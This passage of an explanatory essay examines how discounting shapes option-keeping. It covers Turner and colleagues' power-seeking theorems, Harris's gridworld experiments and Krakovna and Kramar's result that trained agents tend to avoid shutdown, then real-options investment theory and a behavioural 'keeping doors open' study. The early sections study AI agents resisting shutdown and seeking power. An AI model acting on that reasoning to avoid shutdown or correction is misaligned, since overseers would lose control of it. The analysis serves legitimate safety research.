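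The proposition does not give the size of the tendency, which can be very small for an impatient agent. Suppose that going left leads to one intermediate state and then to a single end state, while going right leads to another intermediate state and then to a choice of two. The conditions are met, and with uniform rewards the chance that right is better is as follows:

| γ | Chance that the larger branch is best |
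|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 67% |

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the two intermediate states and has no reason to prefer either. At γ = 0.1 it prefers the side with more options only slightly more than half the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry required by Proposition 6.9 is hard to satisfy. Theorem 6.13 applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future (labelled γ = 1 in the paper). Such an agent ignores any reward it gains or misses before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The theorem compares sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state forever or going round a cycle. If one set contains a copy of another, average-optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set, even if it takes longer to reach. In the example of two end states against three,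 60% of such agents would wait for the three, whether the wait lasted one step or a million.

The paper's main result on shutdown applies to this second, perfectly patient case. A shutdown state is terminal, so it offers only one long-run pattern, while staying on offers others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state permanently, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. An average-optimal player therefore avoids being caught under most reward functions, although most of these do not resemble the game's usual score.

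Some of this carries over to values of γ just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at all values close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment, and 0.99 may not be close enough, as the 100-step column of the first table shows. The continuity result applies only to POWER. Turner and colleagues leave connecting what is optimal at γ = 1 with what is optimal just below it to future work, and they only conjecture that optimal policies at γ ≈ 1 tend to accumulate resources.

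For any single reward function, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1 (Blackwell optimality), but no single threshold works for all reward functions. In the example with two immediate end states and three later ones, if the best later end state is only slightly better than the best immediate one and the waiting state has a low reward, the agent waits only when γ is very close to 1. The share of agents that wait therefore approaches 60% gradually, from 56% at γ = 0.9 to 59.6% at γ = 0.99.

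### When the best action changes with γ

Version 6 also has a theorem on when discounting can affect the agent's choice at all. It covers deterministic environments. Let A and B be two states to which the agent can move from its current state. Some reward function makes the best move depend on γ exactly when there is such a pair for which B leads in one step to a state C, A does not lead to C in one step, and at least one of the following holds:

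- the agent cannot move to C directly from where it is now;
- A leads in one step neither back to itself nor to B.

In the example of two end states against three, A can be one of the immediate end states, B the waiting state and C one of the end states reached through B. If C has a large reward, A a small one and every other state none, an impatient agent goes to A and a patient one goes through B to C. If the agent could choose only among end states one step away, it would prefer the same one at every γ.

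Nearly any environment with some structure satisfies this condition. Turner proves that if no reward function's best action depends on γ, then no action is more likely to be optimal than any other. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, independent rewards from a single continuous distribution, and that every course open to the agent is best for some reward function. At γ = 0, the agent moves to the next state with the highest reward, and each next state is equally likely to be that one. If raising γ never changes the best action, these odds stay equal. Under these assumptions, agents tend towards states with more options only because patience changes what some of them do.

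The action that seeks less POWER can be more likely to be optimal. Version 6 and Turner's thesis both contain an environment where going right leads to a state with a real choice, while going up leads to a state with only one possible course. Going right therefore seeks more POWER at every γ above 0. Rewards here have the distribution function x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. But at γ = 0.12, going up is more likely to be optimal.

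The thesis gives the probability of going up as about 0.91, but only the direction should be relied on. In a choice between two next states with independent rewards, all rewards after the first are together worth at most γ/(1−γ), or 0.14 at this γ. With this distribution, that could raise the probability of going up from 50% to at most 66%. The example is meant to refute the idea that the action with more POWER is always more likely, and even a small majority for going up is enough to do that.

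### Near options and far options

An agent with a very low γ still values options, but only those it can use almost immediately. Turner's thesis makes this exact for γ = 0. If each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the POWER of a state depends only on how many states the agent can move to next. With k next states and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is k/(k+1), the same formula as for the best of k draws in the first section. The most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors, even if all of them are dead ends.

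Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran experiments to measure how POWER changes as γ rises. The environments are gridworlds, in which the agent can step to a neighbouring open cell or stay put. Harris drew many random reward functions, with each cell's reward uniform between 0 and 1, and used value iteration (a standard algorithm for solving MDPs) to find each cell's optimal value under each function. Averaging these values over the reward functions gives an estimate of each cell's POWER. Harris repeated the calculation for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

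In a maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. It was roughly the same at all junctions, regardless of their position in the maze. This agrees with Turner's formula. A junction with three exits offers four next states, counting staying put, so its POWER should be close to 4/5. The corresponding values are 3/4 for a corridor and 2/3 for a dead end.

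Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of immediate moves. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right-hand corner, while from the other, nearer the middle, it can reach any cell within 7 steps. The junctions were practically equivalent for the short-sighted agent. For the far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), the more central one had clearly more POWER, and the highest values were concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A larger grid of 220 cells gave the same contrast between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

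The heat maps can exaggerate the value of the central cells, because Harris rescales the colours for each value of γ. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Neighbouring cells in the maze can therefore differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Multiplied by γ/(1−γ), this is at most 0.99 units of total reward, less than the maximum reward for a single step. In a maze without one-way doors, a patient agent should not give up much reward for a central position, because it can always walk there later. It has more reason to avoid moves it cannot undo.

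In the limit where γ = 1, every state has the same POWER if the agent can get from any state to any other. Whatever the environment, no action raises the agent's POWER in expectation. Every state it can ever reach already counts in full, so it can only keep its options or lose them. An agent with a lower γ can raise its POWER by moving closer to states it can already reach. Turner suggests, without proving it, that less patient agents may tend to gather this short-term POWER, while very patient agents gather long-term POWER.

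POWER does not always increase with the planning horizon. Harris also remarks that it does, which may be true of these gridworlds, where the agent can stay on its favourite cell. But Turner and colleagues describe a state from which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1. It falls because an agent that looks only one step ahead can take the better of the two rewards, while a patient agent must allow for the fact that it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

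These calculations show what optimal agents could achieve and don't include observations of trained agents. They also vary only γ and give the agent no last step. In reply to a reader's comment, Harris explained that one could add a fixed lifespan by sending the agent to a "death" state after N turns, and called this an interesting experiment to run.

### What the shutdown theorem for trained agents assumes

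Thorstad notes that several later power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model. One of them addresses an obvious objection to averaging over all reward functions, which is that training does not pick a goal at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and there are usually many of these. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level, may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level, since both goals fit its behaviour in training.

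Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the compatible reward functions, an assumption that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also singles out in its account of the argument. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state seen in training, so the training data do not constrain the rewards in the new situation.

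The proof uses another swap. It takes a compatible reward function under which shutdown is the best action, and exchanges the shutdown state's reward with that of another state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if the discounted number of visits to the other state is above 1, avoiding shutdown is now the better choice. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

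Krakovna and Kramar list a "high discount factor" among their simplifying assumptions, but the value required can be quite low. If the agent can reach a state on step ℓ and stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(ℓ−1)/(1−γ). This exceeds 1 under the following conditions:

| Step on which the agent can first reach the state | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.618 |
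| 10 | 0.824 |
| 100 | 0.966 |

A state one step away counts at any γ above 0. Steeper discounting reduces the number of states that count, and so lowers the guaranteed share of compatible reward functions that avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach 2 suitable states in one step, 10 within three steps and 100 within ten. The theorem then guarantees a share of at least 67% at γ = 0.3, 91% at γ = 0.65 and 99% at γ = 0.9.

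These thresholds are much lower than those for waiting. A hundred-step wait for three end states required a γ of 0.996, whereas a state a hundred steps away requires 0.966 here. The thresholds differ because an agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever in Turner and colleagues' model, but only once in Krakovna and Kramar's. If Krakovna and Kramar's agent also collected the shutdown reward forever, the discounted number of visits to the shutdown state would be 1/(1−γ), which is more than for any state that takes longer to reach. The swap would then work only for states one step away, unless the agent did not discount at all.

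Counting the reward once seems more natural for an agent that is switched off and collects nothing afterwards. But it makes survival look better, particularly when no reward is assumed to be negative. If every further step gave the agent a negative reward, shutdown would prevent further losses, and the agent could prefer it at any γ.

Under the theorem's assumptions, steep discounting weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. If the agent can reach another state in one step and stay there, at least half of the compatible reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown at any γ above 0.

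## The value of waiting to invest when the investor is impatient

The agents in Turner and colleagues' models keep options open by moving towards states with more choices. An investor can often keep options open by waiting. The owner of a forest can clear it next year as easily as this year, but cannot bring it back afterwards. Waiting delays the returns from the cleared land, but the owner may learn in the meantime that clearing the forest would be a mistake.

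*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) gave this argument its standard form. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

### Deciding now or one period later

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. In each, a landowner decides whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what it is worth at the start of the second period. An owner who has waited can then choose the better option, and the average value of choosing this way is never lower than that of committing to either option beforehand. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages therefore undervalues waiting. Fisher admits that he and generations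 of cost-benefit analysts have done this. Henry proves that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in numbers. A project costs 1 and turns out to be worth either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. The investor finds out which one period later. Investing now is worth

1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1

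on average. An investor who waits pays only in the good case, which is worth

γ × 1/2 × (4 − 1) = 1.5γ.

Waiting is therefore better if γ is above 2/3. The break-even condition gives the same answer. Postponing a project worth 1 by one period reduces its present value by 1 − γ, but lets the investor avoid a loss of 1 with probability 1/2. This flexibility gain of 1/2 comes one period later, so it is worth γ/2 today, which exceeds 1 − γ when γ is above 2/3.

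The discount rate above which investors should invest at once, rather than wait, depends on how long the news takes to arrive. It is 50% a year if the news takes one year, 8.4% if it takes five years, and 4.1% if it takes ten.

Whether waiting is better also depends on how good the project looks today. If the good outcome is worth 10, investing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4.5γ, so waiting is better only if γ is above 8/9. If the good outcome is worth only 2, investing now is worth nothing on average, so waiting is better at every γ above 0.

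Economists measure the worth of waiting in two ways, and impatience affects them differently. Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value* is the value of the information to an investor who waits, which is γ/2 in the main example. The *option value of waiting* is what an investor gains by being free to invest later instead of having to decide now. In the same example, it is 1.5γ − 1, or zero if that is negative. At γ = 0.9, the information is worth 0.45 and the freedom to wait is worth 0.35. At γ = 0.5, the information is still worth 0.25, but the freedom to wait is worth nothing because the investor would invest at once anyway. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but Traeger shows that they coincide only in some cases, such as when the good outcome is worth 2.

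If the investor learns nothing by waiting, the postponed project is worth γ, which is always less than 1. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point and adds that waiting can have irreversible effects of its own. For example, postponing climate policy avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but the planet keeps warming.

Few studies have measured how much the chance to learn is worth. The OECD chapter cites one on forests in Costa Rica, where the chance to learn justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, where respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

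### An investment opportunity as a call option

A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. A firm that can postpone a project has a similar right to pay the project's cost and receive an asset whose value varies. Economists call such an opportunity a *real option*. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing.

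Waiting has value only if the firm can invest later and cannot get its money back once it has invested. Pindyck argues that most large investments meet both conditions. Only steelmakers have a use for a steel plant, and they will not pay much for one when demand for steel is low. Even office equipment and trucks, which many firms could use, resell for well below their purchase price.

Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now and, from next year on, for either $150 or $50 with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10% the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. Building now gives up that option, so its full cost is $1,186, which exceeds the factory's value. The firm should therefore wait if it can, though it should build if the choice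 is now or never. If the factory cost less than $642, building now would be better, because the lost year of revenue would outweigh the protection against a low price.

### McDonald and Siegel's model

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, model an investor who receives news continuously, rather than all at once as in the examples so far. The value of the completed project, V, changes continuously and at random. It grows at an average rate of α a year (the *drift*), and its yearly percentage changes have a variance of σ², where σ is the *volatility*. The investor always knows the current V and can pay a fixed cost F at any time to receive the completed project. The opportunity never expires.

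Because of this, and because V's percentage changes always follow the same distribution, the investor's position depends only on V, not the date. The best rule is to invest as soon as V reaches some fixed level C, the *trigger*. The investor then gains C − F, but at an unknown date, so valuing the rule today requires the average discount factor over the possible dates.

A short argument gives the weight. If V is raised to a power β, the result grows at an average rate of ½σ²β(β−1) + αβ. Suppose that β makes this rate equal to the discount rate ρ:

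½σ²β(β−1) + αβ − ρ = 0.

Growth and discounting then cancel out, so today's value of V^β equals C^β times the average weight of the date when V reaches C. The average weight is therefore (V/C)^β, and the option is worth

(C − F) × (V/C)^β.

The equation has two solutions, and the relevant one is above 1. It exists if ρ is greater than α. Otherwise V would grow at least as fast as the investor discounts it, and, as Pindyck points out, the investor would never stop waiting.

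A higher trigger brings a larger gain but a longer wait. Raising C by 1% lowers the average weight by about β%, so waiting is more expensive when β is large. The value of the option is highest at

C = F × β/(β−1).

A higher discount rate raises β, which lowers both the trigger and the value of the option.

### How impatience changes the answer

The table below is for a project with no drift (α = 0) and σ² = 0.02 (a volatility of about 14% a year). The project is currently worth what it costs (V = F), so investing now would gain nothing, and all of the option's value comes from being able to wait. McDonald and Siegel report the figures for a discount rate (ρ) of 2%, and the other rows follow from their formulas. With continuous discounting, the effective horizon is 1/ρ.

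| Discount rate ρ | Effective horizon | β | Invest when V reaches | Option's worth per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 2 | 2.00F | 25.0 cents |
| 6% | 17 years | 3 | 1.50F | 14.8 cents |
| 12% | 8 years | 4 | 1.33F | 10.5 cents |
| 20% | 5 years | 5 | 1.25F | 8.2 cents |

Suppose that keeping the option costs a one-off fee of 10 cents per dollar of project cost, and that an investor who does not pay must invest now or never. The investor should pay the fee at a discount rate of 12% but not at 20%. The break-even rate is about 13.4%, which lies between the average cost of capital (8.4%) and the average hurdle rate (15.7%) that Gormsen and Huber found. A firm that applied the average hurdle rate would therefore turn the option down even though its investors would want it.

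Without a fee, even very impatient investors should wait for some margin above cost. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the option is still worth nearly 4 cents, and the trigger is about 10% above cost. Investors give up very little by postponing a project that is worth little more than it costs. News also starts to arrive immediately, so the benefit of waiting is not discounted over a long delay.

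A patient investor may never invest. With no drift, the probability that V ever reaches the trigger is V/C, which is one half at a discount rate of 2% and four fifths at 20%.

Impatience matters less when the project is more volatile. With no drift, the trigger and the option's worth depend only on the ratio of ρ to σ², so doubling the variance has the same effect as halving the discount rate. At a variance of 0.04, which McDonald and Siegel give as typical of the stock market, the option is worth 11.5 cents to an investor with a discount rate of 20%, so the 10-cent fee is now worth paying. Volatility raises the option's worth because the investor profits from large rises in V but can decline to invest after a fall.

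A negative drift in V can reduce the option's value more than impatience does. At a discount rate of 2%, the option's value drops from 25 cents to 6.3 cents if V shrinks by 5% a year on average. If V shrinks by 25% a year, the option is worth only 1.4 cents, and raising the discount rate to 5% makes no visible difference.

The trigger also implies a hurdle rate. If the project's expected income is level and lasts forever, V is the yearly income divided by ρ, and the investor should wait until the yearly income reaches a share ρβ/(β−1) of the cost. That share is 4%, 9%, 16% and 25% for the four rows of the table. For an investor with a discount rate of 8.4% it is 11.8%, close to the average hurdle rate of 11.5% that Gormsen and Huber found where forecasts included all overhead. The value of waiting could therefore account for a gap of about 3 percentage points even if the firm is not impatient.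 However, the variance of 0.02 is only an assumption, so the match does not show that firms reason in this way.

### A chance that the project becomes worthless

Waiting also carries the risk that the opportunity disappears. One of McDonald and Siegel's examples is an innovator who holds back a new product while a competitor may launch a better one. They model this by letting V fall permanently to zero at a constant hazard rate h. The formulas stay the same, except that ρ + h replaces ρ.

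An investor with a discount rate of 2% who faces a hazard rate of 10% a year should therefore use the 12% row of the table, investing when V reaches 1.33F and paying up to 10.5 cents for the option. If the hazard rate is 18%, the 20% row applies and the investor should refuse the 10-cent fee. The break-even hazard rate for this investor is about 11.4%. Adding the hazard rate to the discount rate is the continuous-time version of the earlier rule that an agent facing a hazard should act as if its discount factor were γ(1−h).

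The result assumes that the collapse is unrelated to V's other movements and that V does not grow faster beforehand to make up for the risk. For options on shares, the second assumption is usually false. When a share may become worthless, investors hold it only if they expect it to grow faster in the meantime. Robert Merton showed that the risk of ruin then makes a call option on the share more valuable. McDonald and Siegel's investor gets no such compensation, so the same risk makes the option less valuable.

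### Opportunities that expire

Many opportunities have a known last day. On that day the investor can only invest or give up, so the plain net present value rule applies and the trigger is F. Before then the trigger is higher, but it falls towards F as the date approaches. An option with an expiry date is worth less than one without, since the holder of an unlimited option could treat it as if it expired. McDonald and Siegel have no formula for this case, which generally requires numerical methods.

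A perfectly patient investor (ρ = 0) loses nothing by waiting if the project has no drift, so it is best to wait until the last day. With V = F and σ² = 0.02 as before, the option is worth 5.6 cents per dollar of cost with one year left, 12.6 cents with five and 17.7 cents with ten. Even this investor should refuse the 10-cent fee if the option has less than about 3.2 years left. Discounting can only lower these values, so no investor should pay 10 cents for a one-year option on this project.

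In many countries, patent holders face this decision every year, when they must pay a fee or lose the patent permanently. *Patents as Options* (Pakes, 1984) models renewals in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The holder should pay if the coming year's returns, plus the value of being able to renew again next year, exceed the fee. Accepting a loss this year can therefore make sense, especially if the holder may still discover a more profitable use for the idea. The value of being able to renew falls as the patent ages, because fewer years remain and the fees rise. In the last year the law allows, that value is zero, so the holder should pay only if that year's returns cover the fee.

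Oil and gas leases show how firms behave as a deadline approaches. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, where about 92% of leases gave the firm three years to drill a well. The firm kept the lease only if it drilled a producing well in time. It could then hold the lease for as long as production lasted and drill more wells later. Drilling rose sharply in the months before the first lease in an area was due to expire. About 78% of leases allowed the firm to buy an extension, usually of two years, and there was a second, smaller peak in drilling two years after the first. When the first lease to expire had an extension clause, the first peak was smaller and the second larger than when it had none.

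The deadline ended the option to postpone the first well, but drilling that well kept open the option to drill others. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some wells, especially those drilled just before large areas of land came off lease, had negative expected profits. For these wells, the expected loss was the cost of keeping the option to drill more. Years later, many firms had not used that option, and 74% of the areas where firms had drilled had only one well.

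### Risk aversion and the value of the project

The results so far assume that investors are indifferent to risk. If they are risk-averse, higher volatility can lower the option's value, because they may demand a higher return for holding a riskier asset. McDonald and Siegel (1986), the published version of the paper, assumes risk-averse investors who are well diversified. It still finds that waiting until the benefits are twice the cost can be best for reasonable parameter values. Pindyck shows that if some traded asset moves exactly with V, market prices determine the option's value. Without such an asset, the investor has to choose a discount rate, and economic theory alone does not determine the correct one.

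The table also holds V fixed while ρ changes. This is reasonable if the investor can sell the completed project at its market price. The buyers' discount rates then determine V, and the investor's impatience affects only the value of waiting.

For an investor who has to hold the project and collect its returns, however, a higher ρ also lowers V, especially if the project pays late. Boyle and Guthrie, in *Cashflow Immediacy and the Value of Investment Timing*, use the fact that changes in discount rates have the largest effect on distant cash flows. When the rate rises from 2% to 12%, a payment due in one year loses about 10% of its present value, while a payment due in 20 years loses about 86%. For such an investor, impatience makes both waiting and investing less attractive, and can lengthen the wait.

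## When a short-sighted agent keeps its options open anyway

An impatient agent can keep its options open as long as a patient one, or longer, when doing so means putting off a payment that would end the choice. Impatience makes that delay more attractive. It has the opposite effect when the agent must pay now to have a choice later, as with a refundable ticket.

Suppose a mining company can pay 10 today for access to a second site, and having a choice of sites raises its profit by 1 a year on average, starting this year. If the gains continue forever, they are worth 1/(1−γ) today, so the company should pay if its discount factor γ is above 0.9.

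Now suppose the company owns an idle mine. Keeping it idle costs 1 a year, starting this year, and closing it permanently requires a clean-up that costs 10. The discounted cost of staying idle forever is 1/(1−γ), which is less than 10 if γ is below 0.9, so only an impatient owner keeps the mine, and with it the option to reopen. At γ = 0.5, staying idle costs only 2, so the owner would keep the mine even if it could never reopen. If the chance of reopening is worth 0.2 a year, the threshold rises to 0.92, and owners with γ between 0.9 and 0.92 keep the mine too.

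Both effects can occur in one decision. For example, a project might cost 1 and pay either 10 or nothing one step later, with equal probability. The investor learns the payoff after one step, whether or not it has invested. Investing now is worth 5γ − 1, and waiting for the news is worth γ × 1/2 × (10γ − 1).

| γ | Investing now | Waiting one step | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.01 | never invest |
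| 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.04 | wait |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | invest now |
| 0.95 | 3.75 | 4.04 | wait |

The investor should invest at once if γ is between about 0.23 and 0.87. A more patient investor waits for the news because it is worth the delay, while a less patient one waits to put off paying. Below γ = 0.1, even a project that is certain to pay 10 is not worth its cost, so the investor holds the opportunity forever without using it. Traeger's example had only one threshold because the payoff arrived as soon as the investor paid.

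Chetty (2007), in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*, finds a similar pattern in a model of total investment. A higher interest rate raises the cost of capital, which discourages investment, but it also raises the cost of delaying a project to gather information. At low rates the cost of delay matters more, so a rise in the interest rate increases investment.

### What stays the same when the discount rate changes

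The effect of a higher discount rate also depends on what else changes with it. Suppose there is no uncertainty, and a project that costs F has a value V that grows by α a year. An investor who waits a little longer loses ρV a year through discounting, gains αV through growth, and saves ρF by paying later. It should therefore invest once

(ρ − α)V ≥ ρF.

If the project's value V grows at a fixed rate α, the investor should wait until V reaches ρ/(ρ−α) times the cost, where ρ is the discount rate. This multiple falls as ρ rises, so a more impatient investor invests sooner. Alvarez and Koskela (2002), in *Irreversible Investment Under Interest Rate Variability*, give an example where the project costs 1 and its value grows by 1% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the investor should invest in year 92, when the project is worth 1.25. At 1.5%, the investor should wait until year 179, when it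 is worth 3. (The paper gives the starting value as 0.1, but these dates correspond to 0.5.)

The result reverses if the project's payout is fixed instead. The payout is the income a completed project brings its owner each year, as a share of its value. If the project's market price gives its owners a total return of ρ, the payout equals ρ − α. With the payout fixed, waiting costs the investor the same share of V at every discount rate, but the saving from paying later grows with ρ. The investor should wait until V reaches ρ divided by the payout, so a higher discount rate lengthens the wait.

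Impatience also lengthens the wait for an investor who will hold the project and live off its income. For this investor, (ρ − α)V is the project's yearly income. The investor waits until that income reaches ρF, which is higher when the investor is more impatient.

Uncertainty raises these triggers without changing their direction. The table applies McDonald and Siegel's rule with the same variance as before (0.02):

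| Discount rate ρ | Growth fixed at zero: invest when V reaches | Payout fixed at 4%: invest when V reaches | Investor holds a project whose income has no drift: invest when yearly income reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00F | 1.39F | 4% of F |
| 6% | 1.50F | 2.00F | 9% of F |
| 12% | 1.33F | 3.36F | 16% of F |

A claim that impatient investors wait less, or more, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is held fixed.

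Ingersoll and Ross (1992), in *Waiting to Invest*, study investment when future interest rates are uncertain. They conclude that a fall in rates may not raise investment, because almost every project "competes with itself postponed". A lower rate makes a project more valuable if started now, but it can also raise the value of starting it later.

This can happen even if the project's income is certain. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $10 a year forever, starting a year after purchase. The interest rate is 9% this year and will settle next year at either 6% or 12%, with equal probability. Buying now gains $23.90 on average. Waiting a year and buying only if the rate has fallen gains $30.60, so the firm should wait. If the two possible future rates are 5% and 11% instead, the machine is much more attractive and buying now gains $42.60, but waiting gains $45.90, so the firm should still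 wait.

This year's rate, however, affects only the cost of paying now rather than next year. With future rates of 6% and 12%, the firm should buy now only if this year's rate is below about 1.7%. A high rate this year favours waiting, as it does for the owner of the idle mine.

Dias and Shackleton (2005), in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*, extend Ingersoll and Ross's model to projects with perpetual income and to the decision to abandon a project. They find substantial hysteresis even when unrecoverable costs are small, meaning that a firm that invested because rates changed may keep the project after rates change back.

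### Investors who are impatient only about the near future

The investors discussed so far discount at the same rate however far away a payoff is. Many people instead show *present bias*, meaning they are impatient about the near future but patient when all the choices are far off. Someone may prefer two apples in 101 days to one in 100 days, but one apple today to two tomorrow. Such a person makes plans and later wants to change them.

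Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, add present bias to the standard model of waiting to invest. The "present" lasts for a random time, and the investor multiplies any payoff that arrives after it by a fixed fraction below one, on top of ordinary discounting. When one present ends, another begins, and the investor then favours payoffs that arrive within the new one. Grenadier and Wang treat the investor in each present as a separate self who cannot commit later selves to a plan. *Naive* investors wrongly believe that their later selves will stick to the current plan, while *sophisticated* investors know that they will not.

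The results depend on whether the investment pays a lump sum or a stream of income. The figures below come from applying Grenadier and Wang's formulas to one of their examples, in which the discount rate is 5%, volatility is 40% a year, the present lasts three years on average, and later payoffs count for 30% of their size.

| Investor | Lump sum: invest when the project's value reaches | Stream: invest when yearly income reaches |
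|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 3.30 times the cost | 16% of the cost |
| Present-biased, naive | 1.79 times the cost | 45% of the cost |
| Present-biased, sophisticated | 1.74 times the cost | 40% of the cost |

With a lump sum, present-biased investors invest earlier than consistent ones. If the present ends before they invest, they discount the whole net gain to 30% of its size, so waiting is risky. Sophisticated investors have a further reason to hurry, because they know their later selves will also invest too early by the current self's standards. This makes the option less valuable to leave to a later self. Grenadier and Wang compare this to a race against competitors, with the investor's own future selves as the competitors.

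Even a mild bias can have a large effect. In another of their examples, the present lasts about ten weeks on average and later payoffs lose only 10% of their value. The sophisticated investor's trigger is 1.75 times the cost, compared with 2.88 for a consistent investor. A consistent investor would need a discount rate of about 19%, rather than 5%, to act the same way.

When an investment yields a stream of income, the investor pays the whole cost now, but most of the income arrives later and counts for less. In the table's example, the stream is worth only 39% as much to a present-biased investor as to a consistent one. The present-biased investor therefore waits for a much higher income before investing. Sophisticated investors still invest earlier than naive ones because they fear what their later selves will do, but the lower value of the income outweighs this effect. If the stream lasts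 for a limited time, the two effects cancel at a certain length. Sophisticated investors invest earlier than consistent ones if the stream is shorter than this, and later if it is longer.

Grenadier and Wang suggest that this difference may matter in property development, where some developers sell their buildings on completion for a lump sum and others keep them and collect rent. If both are present-biased, those who sell would build too early and those who keep would be more cautious. This prediction fits the view of observers who have blamed overbuilding in US office markets on developers who sell, but Grenadier and Wang do not test it against data on individual developers.

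Their model assumes that the investor cannot sell the project. Schosser (2016), in *Time (in)consistency and real options*, shows that access to financial markets can remove the effect of present bias. An investor who wants money sooner can borrow at the market rate instead of rushing the project, and can then time the investment to maximise its market value. The same is true if traded assets can reproduce the project's payoffs.

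In Schosser's numerical example, a project costs 100 and is currently worth 125. One period later it will be worth 156.25 with probability 75%, or 100 otherwise. Investing now gains 25. For a risk-neutral investor who can borrow and lend at 5%, waiting is worth about 40, however present-biased the investor is. But a risk-averse investor who cannot borrow invests early if they value later payoffs at less than about 82% of their size, a threshold that depends on how risk-averse they are. Present bias therefore matters most for people who cannot borrow against future payoffs.

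### Options that cost nothing to keep

An agent that counts only the current step's reward should not give up any of that reward to keep an option open. If keeping the option doesn't reduce the reward, the agent is indifferent between keeping it and losing it.

An indifferent agent's behavior depends on details that a patient agent would ignore. If it tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to keep a free option, the chance that the option survives ten steps is 1 in 1,024. If it leaves things as they are unless it has a reason to change them, the option survives indefinitely. The option also survives if getting rid of it takes any effort. For example, someone who cares only about today has no reason to spend ten minutes cancelling a free library card.

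A small immediate reward is enough to end this kind of option-keeping. The same person would sell the card for a penny, however useful it might be next year, whereas a patient agent who expected to use the card would refuse. The two can therefore keep the same options for years and behave differently as soon as they are offered such a reward for giving them up.

### People who pay to keep doors open

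People sometimes give up money to keep options that bring them no gain. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, showed this with a computer game. The player sees three doors and has 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opens a room, and each further click in the room pays a small random amount of money. Switching rooms uses a click but earns nothing. In one version, the doors are always available. In the other, each click shrinks the doors the player is not using by one fifteenth of their original width, so a door disappears permanently after 15 clicks without a visit. One click on a shrinking door restores it to full size.

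In the first experiment, with 157 participants, all three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay there. Players switched rooms an average of 7.5 times when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could disappear. Shin and Ariely estimated the lost earnings at 8% and 14%, respectively.

Players did not know at first that the rooms paid equally well, so some switching was a reasonable way to learn. Two findings suggest that learning does not explain the whole difference. During the last ten clicks, when saving a door could bring almost no gain, players still switched 1.3 times if doors could disappear and 0.75 times if they could not. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players beforehand that the rooms had equal averages, but this did not significantly reduce the effect of disappearing doors. Charging 3 cents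 per switch in a third experiment did not significantly reduce it either, and players switched 13.3 times with disappearing doors and 5.4 times with permanent ones.

The fourth experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or simply disliked losing a door. Some players could bring back a vanished door for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When this was free, losing a door didn't limit what a player could do later, so a player who cared only about flexibility should have treated the doors as permanent. But players who could bring doors back for free switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for permanent doors and 12.8 times for doors that disappeared for good. Only the difference from permanent doors was statistically significant. Shin and Ariely conclude that an aversion to loss explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility.

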